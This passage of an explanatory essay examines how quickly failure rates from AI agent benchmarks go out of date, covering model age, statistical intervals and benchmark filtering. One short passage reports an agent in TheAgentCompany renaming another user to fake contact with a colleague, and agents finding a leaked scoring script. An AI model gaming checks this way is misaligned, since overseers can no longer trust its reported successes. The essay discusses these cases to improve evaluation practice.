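# How long evidence that AI agents fail stays valid as models change

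## Why a failure rate for AI agents goes out of date

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test of AI agents on paid freelance projects and reported that the best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. On 10 November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

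Journalists, managers and officials cite failure rates to argue that AI cannot yet do some kind of work, and they often keep citing them long after developers have replaced the tested models. The failures did happen, but over time they become weaker evidence for a claim about the present, such as "AI agents fail at most freelance work". How quickly the evidence weakens varies a good deal between studies.

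An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model behind a chatbot that answers single questions becomes an agent when a program gives it a client's brief, a folder of files and several hours to produce a floor plan. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Trained reviewers score the agent's work by deciding whether a reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's.

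The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries and budget. Changing any part of it can change an agent's score even if the model stays the same. The data company Scale AI built one test, the *Remote Labor Index*, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to Scale AI's ranking page, some agents worked through a command-line program called OpenHands and others through a simulated desktop with mouse and keyboard. All of them had the same prompt, tools for making images, speech and video, and a limit of $30 per project.

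A frontier model is the most capable model publicly available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the frontier model from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5 Pro overtook it 61 days later, at least on the measure explained in the next part. A failure rate is the share of attempted tasks that did not meet the study's standard of success. On the Remote Labor Index, a score of 2.5% means a failure rate of 97.5%. A video that breaks off halfway and a logo that looks like a child's drawing count equally as failures. A snapshot result is a score that researchers obtained once, for particular models in a particular harness. The 2.5% is a snapshot result for Manus, a commercial agent, as it stood in October 2025.

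### How quickly the models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each frontier model stays in the lead, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for general capability, giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so old scores change slightly, and a developer that tunes a model to popular benchmarks can raise its score above its real ability.

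On this index, GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release on 14 March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

The count somewhat overstates the turnover. Epoch AI treats any rise in the top estimated score as a change of leader, and some leads ended on differences smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In the data behind the count, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. In the data of 1 September 2026, Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. Both models were already out when Epoch AI made the earlier list, so the order changed because the index changed. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index in one batch that summer, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

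The top score is a steadier guide than the name of the model that holds it. The top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without reasoning training, it rose 6 points a year. Seven weeks at the faster rate adds about two points, which is well within the margin of error for a single model. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 159.0 to 164.9.

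At that rate, a year-old frontier model has a time horizon about one seventh as long as the current leader's, if gains on the index still correspond to gains in time horizon as they did at launch, which is uncertain. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

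Progress on a general index does not pass evenly into any one test, and the reason helps to explain how a failure rate can sit near 100% for a long time and then fall quickly. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a logistic curve that relates a model's ECI to its expected score. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − b)))

where c is the model's ECI, b is the ECI at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steeply the curve climbs. The slope at any point is a × score × (1 − score). At a score of 2.5% that is about 0.024a, and at 50% it is 0.25a, so the same small gain in capability moves the score roughly ten times as far in the middle of the range as it does near the floor.

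A benchmark on which every agent fails is therefore a poor measure of how close the agents are to succeeding. On the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI lists GPT-5 at 1.67% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 1.25%, a gap of about one project, although Gemini 3 Pro scores three points higher on the ECI. Nobody yet knows how closely the Remote Labor Index follows a curve of this shape. But a score of 2.5% is too close to zero to show that agents were nowhere near doing the work.

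Publication also adds a delay, because researchers need time to run a study, write it up and take it through review. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. The study's participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time Axios wrote about the study, ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2, which scores 153 on the ECI, compared with about 129 for the 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

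Outdated descriptions last even longer than outdated scores, because nobody has to rewrite them when a score changes. In July 2026, the top score in the ranking on Scale AI's page was 15.8%, but the text above it had the heading "Absolute Automation is Near Zero". Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a short guide to the benchmark, still put current scores "in the low single-digit percentages" in mid-November 2026, after the 41.3% score had been reported. Even the article that reported 41.3% gives the same list of the work agents do best (audio, images, reports, looking up data) that Scale AI drew up from the agents of 2025.

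### What people conclude from a failure

Skeptics take failures as evidence of limits that a new release does not remove. For example, an agent may invent a source, lose track of a long task, or draw a house whose windows move from one view to the next. Skeptics attribute these faults to the way language models work, and expect the next model to reduce them but not eliminate them. Higher scores then create another danger, because people stop checking a system that is usually right. A failure rate alone is not enough evidence that these limits are built in, but some failures do have causes that a model upgrade does not fix. According to Axios, the wrong health advice in the Oxford study came mostly from how users asked their questions. A newer model does not change how worried people describe their symptoms, though it may cope better with a poor description.

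There is also a case for considering old failure studies even if the failures aren't permanent. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves", and she wants peer-reviewed research to provide an outside check. Her argument is about oversight, and she makes no claim about what models will never do. If companies can dismiss studies of their previous model after every release, and each study takes longer than the gap between releases, outside research can never provide that check.

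Proponents answer that tests understate what models can do and that improving models will make the results out of date. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, objected that participants in the Oxford study had used only three particular models. The Center for AI Safety argued from the trend. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, it reported that the best score on the Remote Labor Index had more than quadrupled in under eight months, and called this "a concrete signal of how quickly economically capable AI agents are advancing". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model held the record, repeated the claim in his newsletter under the label "Rising automation" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Center is hardly a promoter of the industry, since it works to warn people about the risks of AI.

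The July results also fit the complaint that earlier tests understated the agents' ability, because the Center had paired the new models with a stronger harness. For the same reason, the rise cannot be credited to the models alone. By November the Center was writing that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replied that this was a forecast and that a percentage cannot keep doubling past 100.

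Others treat each result as a dated measurement. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", because somebody may bring out a better system the week after publication. His remark suggests, though he does not say so, that a failure rate holds for the systems tested, under the conditions of the test, and that readers have to work out how far it extends to anything else. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety comes close to this approach. He announced the July record, and Welingelichte Kringen also quotes him as saying that today's AI falls short of professional level on most projects.

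This approach has the advantage that its answer can differ from study to study, but people can abuse it by dismissing a result only because the model tested was old. Somebody still has to show that a newer model does better at the task in question.

Much of the disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. Skeptics hold that an old failure stands until a newer model passes the same test, while proponents give little weight to a result for a model that hardly anyone still uses. I doubt either rule suits every purpose. A hospital deciding whether an agent may advise patients has good reason to side with the skeptics, because a wrong guess would harm patients. An economist forecasting freelance incomes for 2028 would go badly wrong by assuming that agents will still complete only 2.5% of projects.

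Most disputes over a particular study come down to questions that a reader can try to answer, and the early ones often make the later ones easier:

1. Which model did the researchers test, and how old was it when the study appeared?
2. What counted as a failure, on how many tasks, and what does the rate establish by itself?
3. Did the harness, the budget and the prompts let the model perform as well as it could?
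4. Has anyone run the same test on newer models, and under the same conditions?
5. If nobody can simply run it again, for instance because people took part, what other evidence bears on newer systems?
6. Does anyone claim that the failure is built into the technology, and how has that claim fared with later models?
7. Where the average score has risen, does the system also succeed consistently, and can its users tell when it will fail?
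8. What does the trend predict, and how far ahead does the evidence support the prediction?
9. How should someone who relies on the failure rate word it, and when should they check it again?

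## Find out which model was tested, and when

Newer models can come out between a model's release and its test, between the test and the study's publication, and again before someone quotes the failure rate. A news story or a consultant's slide usually gives only the year of publication, if that, so a "2026 study" may describe a model from early 2024. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that it was still the most common main model in papers published in the first three months of 2026.

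The release date is easy to look up if the researchers name the exact version. Anthropic puts the date in its version names, so Claude-3-5-Sonnet-20241022 is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 22 October 2024. If the researchers write only "ChatGPT", the model is hard to identify, because OpenAI has used many models in that product. Studies often leave out the test date. If so, the test must fall between the release of the newest model in the study and the study's first appearance. The study may have first appeared as a preprint, which is posted before peer review and can come out many months before the journal article that people cite.

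Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of the study that tested it. It is easy to calculate, but it leaves out the time between the study's publication and its citation, which grows as long as people keep citing the study.

### Older models, cheaper siblings and unreported settings

Model age also doesn't capture some of the ways a test can fall short of the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three, including testing an older model when a better one is already out and testing a cheaper model from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available, or Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3 Opus was. Anthropic released those two Claude models on the same day, so they are the same age, but their ECI scores differ considerably.

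Researchers may also leave out of the paper whether the model reasoned at length before answering, whether it had tools such as web search, what software ran it, and how they worded the prompts. A reader then cannot tell whether the test understated what the model could do, or by how much.

A reader can tell whether a test used a cheaper, smaller model than the developer's flagship by checking what else the developer was selling on the date of the test. A school that can only afford the small model learns more from a test of that model than from a test of the flagship, but it is a mistake to treat the small model's failures as limits of the large one.

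### How far behind published studies are

David Gringras of Harvard and Misha Salahshoor measured these distances for 18,574 papers. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". From the 112,303 records they found, they kept those that tested a named language model on an applied task, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They used a DeepSeek model to identify which models each paper tested from its title and abstract. Where a paper tested several, they chose the one with the highest ECI score. They then took the difference between that score and the score of the frontier model at the time of the test.

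They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is one major version older and one product tier lower. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model and so had no gap. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Researchers did move to newer models, but the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, and the models they tested improved only about two thirds as fast.

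Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. After they allowed for field and year, the negative papers had tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The lag behind the frontier still matters more for the negative papers, because a newer model can probably do what an older one could, and may also succeed where the older one failed.

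The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date (28% in medicine, 5% in coding). For every paper without one, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. Frontier models keep improving, so assuming an earlier test date means comparing against a weaker frontier model, which makes the gap smaller.

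| How they dated the test | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless the paper states a date | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, unless the paper states a date | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, unless the paper states a date | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a date and whose model has an ECI score | 3.52 |

The 746 dated papers are much closer to the frontier than the headline figure suggests, and the assumption that tests took place 180 days before publication may explain a good part of the gap. The 180 days approximate the usual time between submission and publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit and need time to write up the results. If the typical test took place nearer to a year before publication, the median for the whole collection would fall to 3.83, almost the same as for the dated papers.

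The papers that give a date may also differ from the rest. Authors who tested a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make many of the frontier models, had three to five times the odds of giving a date of authors who tested models from smaller developers. Authors who record the date may also choose their models more carefully. At least a quarter of the 746 dated papers show no gap, against about 17% of the whole collection. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers as if their dates were unknown would separate the explanations. A median near 10 would mean that the rule causes the difference, and a median near 3.5 would mean that authors who give dates test better models.

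Readers who want to know how current a study was when it came out can largely avoid the problem, because the figure of 14.84 compares the undated papers with the frontier on their publication dates, which are known. The smaller figures help in judging whether the researchers chose a reasonable model at the time, and the dated papers suggest that many did.

Tests of old models would do less harm if authors limited their conclusions to the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. They used the DeepSeek model to label the abstracts and corrected for its errors using 231 papers they had coded by hand. The estimate depends partly on the coders' judgement, since it is 50.2% using one of the two coders alone and 58.6% using the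 other. Some of the general conclusions may also be fair. Testing a broad set of frontier models supports a claim about AI better than testing one cheap model does, but the labels treat both the same.

Most papers report little about the model's settings. Of 524 papers that tested a reasoning model and whose full text was available, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. Readers will often have to ask the authors whether the settings allowed a fair test.

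The figure for cheaper siblings is less reliable than the others. Among 4,014 papers whose authors could have used a better sibling released within 90 days of the model they tested, the median shortfall was 12.63 points. But in 2,588 of those papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the better sibling was GPT-4, and their version dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54 points. The shortfall had to be above zero in any case, because Gringras and Salahshoor counted only papers for which a better sibling existed.

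They also broke their own rule to stop if the two people checking the data agreed less often than a preset minimum. The two agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time, below that minimum, but they continued. To fix the disagreement, they used a mechanical rule to pick the most capable model on each paper's list. If anything, this makes the papers look more up to date, since picking the least current model on each list raises the median to 14.01. When a paper listed "ChatGPT" without a version, they counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes the papers look less up to date, since using the paper's date to assign a likelier version lowers the median to 9.01. They did not rerun any experiments, so their results don't establish that any particular paper's conclusion is wrong.

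### How old the models are when studies appear

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated the age of the newest model in each of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age was 281 days, with a range of 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 for the 14 preprints. One journal published an article only three days after accepting it, and the newest model in it was already about 287 days old. Some preprints also used old models, including three that appeared on the same day in July 2026 and had tested models between 455 and 722 days old.

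In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the model families already had a public successor. Only three research teams clearly reran part of their evaluation on a newer model, and only seven studies gave a version as exact as a dated snapshot. Iacono separates model age from claim currency, which is how far a conclusion is still supported after models change. The two differ because a finding about how much students trust a chatbot may still hold after several new models, while a ranking of chatbots may not.

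These figures describe only 40 studies. Iacono chose them by hand to cover a variety of topics, without a fixed search or a record of what he rejected, and he coded them alone. He used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to find candidates, reconcile dates, check calculations and draft the text, and he finished the paper in two days. He published his coding of every study so others can correct it, but nobody else checked it independently. Every study included an OpenAI model, possibly because of how he searched. The gap between journals and preprints is large enough that it is probably real, but the medians could easily change in a larger sample.

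Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) did a much larger count in medicine. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, they collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. They measured the time between a study's publication and the release of the newest model family it named. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026.

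Part of that rise is automatic, because models that their developers no longer update keep getting older. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the average would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023. Medical researchers' moves to newer models offset about 56% of the drift, which was not enough to stop the average from rising.

Randomised trials were the furthest behind of the experimental designs. The median trial tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this is due more to the choice of model than to the years that trials take, because 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

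Bin Tareaf and colleagues cannot fully separate a poor choice of model from a slow trial. Doctors who enrolled patients in 2023 with the ChatGPT of the day and published in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued model, although it was current when they chose it. A slow trial that used an early GPT-4 release would instead count as having used a newer one, because the researchers date GPT-4 by the latest release available at publication. Only 22 trials fell into the group still in development. The finding that trials lag also depends on the statistical method, since a standard regression corrected for the number of comparisons shows no clear difference.

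The lag figures also leave out about half of the records, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked for model names only in titles and abstracts. Like Gringras and Salahshoor, they group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5 when no version is given, so the model tested in a recent paper that uses only the name "ChatGPT" may look older than it is.

All three audits cover applied studies in general, and none singles out benchmarks for AI agents. Iacono included a few agent systems. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 678 records on agents in medicine, their fastest-growing category, but only seven came from a trial or another prospective or observational design. Agent benchmarks may well be more current than medical trials, since their authors often post preprints and can add new models to the results table as they come out. One paper can therefore contain several sets of results from different years.

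### The four dates in one agent study

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in an invented software firm. The agent gets a browser, a code editor and a command line, plus the firm's internal websites for code, shared files, project planning and chat. The benchmark has 175 tasks, from programming to personnel and finance, and the agent must often get information by messaging colleagues, who are played by a language model.

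Each task has several checkpoints worth points, and a program usually checks them, although a language model judges the less clear-cut ones. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also report a score with partial credit:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

On TheAgentCompany, an agent that earns half the points on a task without finishing it scores 0.25. People mostly quote the share of completed tasks, and the paper has two headline figures for that share, depending on the version.

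| | 24.0% completed | 30.3% completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Model released | 22 October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Test took place | between October and December 2024 | after March 2025 |
| Study appeared | December 2024, as a preprint | 2025, in a later version |
| Harness | OpenHands 0.14.2 | OpenHands 0.28.1 |

The first version was very current. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly eight weeks old when the preprint appeared, which matches the median for Iacono's preprints. But it did not lead the ECI, because OpenAI's first reasoning models were already out, and the results do not include o1. Xu and colleagues therefore did not test whether 24.0% was the best that any AI could do in December 2024. A reasoning model would not necessarily have done better, since office work requires clicking through websites as much as reasoning.

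Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 42 of the 175 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53. With partial credit, they scored 34.4% and 39.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested with a newer harness, so the change of model may not account for all of the 11-task gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 26.3% of the tasks with the newer harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cost less per task than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $4.20 compared with $6.30.

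Ten of the twelve models in the 2025 version date from 2024, including GPT-4o at 8.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 3.4%. Dating the table by its newest model makes every score look as recent as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but a reader who quotes GPT-4o's 8.6% is quoting a score for a model from May 2024.

The paper then appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than eight months old by then, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Someone who wrote that "the best agents complete 30% of office tasks, according to a study from December 2025" would give the correct publication date but present an older model's result as the current best.

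A standard citation does not show which model was tested. *TheMCPCompany* (October 2025), a test that builds on the same simulated firm, cites the original as "Xu et al., 2024a". This is normal, since the preprint first appeared in 2024, but the same citation covers both the 24.0% and the 30.3%. A reader who finds either number next to the year 2024 has to open the paper to find the model's name. Anyone who quotes the 24.0% in 2026 is quoting a result for a model released in October 2024.

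A run with a 2026 model would be the best evidence of how agents do on these tasks now. The published table stops at Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the project keeps evaluation results in a public repository, which may include newer ones. Scores on *TheMCPCompany* would not substitute for such a run, because it gives agents a large set of specialised tools, which changes the test.

Rerunning the test exactly as published still means using an old model. Xu et al. used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play the agent's colleagues and to judge work that a simple program cannot check, and they kept it the same for every agent so that scores would be comparable. A newer model in those roles might be a more helpful colleague or a stricter judge, and part of any change in the score would then come from that difference.

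## Work out what one failure rate can establish

On TheAgentCompany, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 42 tasks in late 2024 and failed 133. The successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because completing a task shows that the agent can do it, at least under the test conditions, while a failure shows only that this model, in this harness, did not complete the task on that attempt.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes what a system has done in tests as a lower bound on its abilities. Nobody can be certain how much more it can do. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a claim that a model cannot do something "is only as good as the effort spent asking".

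One obstacle in TheAgentCompany that had little to do with office work was a welcome pop-up on the firm's file-sharing site. The agent in the OpenHands harness, which read web pages as text, got stuck because it could not click the "x" to close it. Xu and colleagues saw less of this problem with OWL RolePlay, a second harness that worked from images of the page. A reader who sees only "task failed" cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood a tax form or never got past the pop-up.

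Sometimes the test is wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flawed questions or grading in all of them, which made the models look substantially worse at physics than they were.

Successes need checking too. An agent in TheAgentCompany could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. A program that checked only the name of the person contacted could have counted this as a success. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare tasks, included a review of the agents' transcripts, partly to catch similar shortcuts, such as finding a leaked copy of the scoring script. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the ability holds only if the agent really did the task.

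How much failures matter depends on the question. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates the most that agents can achieve from their average performance. One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, and even a hundred failures do not show that it can't. An employer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed needs the average, in which failures count as much as successes.

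### How far chance could move the score

An agent that fails all 50 tasks in a test might still succeed on about one such task in 17. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. For a large number n of failures in a row, this value of p is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule is too rough for very small samples, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), still works. Xu and colleagues report that many models completed none of the tasks in finance (only 12 tasks), administration (15) or data science (14). An agent that fails all 12 finance tasks could still have a success rate of up to 22% on similar tasks.

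When there are some successes, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of tasks completed, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers kept drawing new sets of tasks from the same large pool and calculated an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the agent's true completion rate on that pool.

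| Result | Tasks completed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TheAgentCompany | 42 of 175 | 24.0% | 18% to 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on TheAgentCompany | 53 of 175 | 30.3% | 24% to 37% |
| Manus on the Remote Labor Index | 6 of 240 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |

The top of the range for Manus is far below 41.3%, so chance cannot explain the rise on the Remote Labor Index.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It gives nearly the same range for Claude's 24.0%. But when there are no successes, the range has zero width, which wrongly implies that 50 failures prove the agent would always fail.

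Both formulas treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. The US standards agency NIST calls a score on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and an estimate for the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy", according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Claude scored exactly 24.0% on the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany in that run. The range of 18% to 31% is an estimate for other office tasks like them.

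But Xu and colleagues did not draw their tasks at random. They took ideas from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, from their own work experience and from brainstorming with language models. Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources and 28 in project management. An accounting firm's work would look very different, and no interval calculated from these tasks accounts for that difference.

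The interval is also too narrow if tasks tend to fail together, as they would when one pop-up blocks many of them. Miller calculated the effect for reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On one test, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from the true rate by chance. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

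### Whether one agent did better than another

The intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap between 24% and 31%, so it is tempting to conclude that Gemini was no better. The overlap does not establish this. Each interval allows for the chance that the tasks happened to be unusually hard or easy, but both agents had the same tasks, so a hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing the agents task by task. The standard error of the difference is then

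√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the agents' results. The correlation is high if they mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The two standard errors are about 3.2 and 3.5 percentage points. If r were zero, the 95% interval for Gemini's 6.3-point lead would run from −3.0 to 15.6, so Gemini might have been worse. If r is above about 0.54, the whole interval is above zero.

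Whether Gemini's lead over Claude, 53 tasks to 42, could be due to chance depends on which tasks each agent completed. If Gemini completed all of Claude's 42 and 11 others, it won every task on which the two differed. A fair coin would land the same way 11 times in a row about once in 1,000 tries. But Gemini might instead have completed 30 tasks that Claude failed and failed 19 that Claude completed. A coin would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A reader therefore needs the results for each task. Even then, a clear win would reflect the combination of Gemini and its newer harness.

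*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for Mercor, a company that recruits experts, on 26 long engineering tasks. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means matching the estimated best achievable result. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% (interval 46.2% to 63.0%) and GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% (interval 36.5% to 51.9%). The intervals overlap, but a task-by-task comparison puts Fable 5.2 ahead by 3.7 to 17.1 points.

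A table that compares many models also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. The twelve models in the TheAgentCompany paper make 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would still look different at the 95% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher are reliable only if the analyst compares their results question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

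### New benchmarks often leave out what agents can do

Designers of new benchmarks often discard tasks that current models can do, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. When they do, a low first score is partly a result of this selection.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used this filter to build *Humanity's Last Exam*. They tried each question that experts submitted on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. After more than 70,000 attempts, they had about 13,000 questions that the models failed, which went on to human reviewers. The final exam has 2,500 questions. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, and the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. They wrote that the low scores were "partially by design" and attributed the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, since a model can miss a question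 once and get it right the next time. They also warned against reading progress into small changes near zero, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

Designers filter agent benchmarks as well as short-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent, averaged over three attempts, got two thirds of the way from the starting solution to the best achievable result. Of about 400 tasks that passed the automated checks, 26 were included, although some of the others may have been rejected for reasons other than being too easy. Cole and colleagues say that low scores are "partly a consequence of benchmark construction" and do not describe how agents perform on typical engineering work.

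*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of finding answers in a large collection of documents, started with 246 questions and removed the 113 that its two strongest agents both answered correctly. If one of those agents gets 40 of the remaining 133 right, it scores 30% on OfficeQA Pro, but it would score 62% on all 246 questions. An article that reports a 70% failure rate for this agent would be correct about the harder set but wrong about the original one.

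The filter also goes out of date. The researchers removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, without the documents. By the time they wrote the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions that way.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the ranking of models changed depending on which model did the filtering, and that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for models closely related to the filter. Cole and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by filtering with four different models. These included the models ranked second, third and fourth, but not the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its exclusion may explain part of its lead, though it may simply be the better model.

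Failures on the filtered tasks are still real, so someone looking for work that agents cannot yet do should start with the hard tasks. But the failure rate on filtered tasks is a poor estimate of how often agents would fail at a normal day's work.

In TheAgentCompany the bias probably runs the other way. Xu and colleagues don't describe removing tasks because agents could do them. They say their tasks are "on the more straightforward side", because a program had to be able to check the results, and that they left out creative work such as designing a system. A 2024 agent might well have failed at more than 76% of the work in a real software firm.

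### Whether the tasks measure the claimed ability

A precise score on well-chosen tasks can still measure something other than the ability people read into it. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) gives examples of scores that are too low or too high. A model that solves a logic puzzle but gets the required answer format wrong looks worse than it is, and one that passes a multiple-choice medical exam may look as good as a doctor, although exams test only a small part of what doctors do.

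The institute led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers that introduced these benchmarks, which came from the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing up to 2024.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most papers would have to calculate intervals like those above themselves. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Tasks came only from easily obtained data in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly from such data in another 27.0%. About a third (32.4%) included a comparison with people.

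Some of these figures depend on the coders' judgement. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops in 2024, before most current agent benchmarks appeared, and newer ones may be better or worse. *OWE-Bench*, for example, includes intervals and a task-by-task comparison.

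By the review's standards, TheAgentCompany's main gap is the lack of a human score. Xu and colleagues wanted to test professionals on the same tasks but lacked the resources. They also put traps in some of the administrative and personnel tasks that could catch people as well as agents, so people would probably complete fewer than all 175 tasks, but nobody knows how many fewer. Without a human score, a 76% failure rate measures how often the agent failed to meet the checklist, but not how much worse it did than an office worker would.

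### Which conclusions go out of date first

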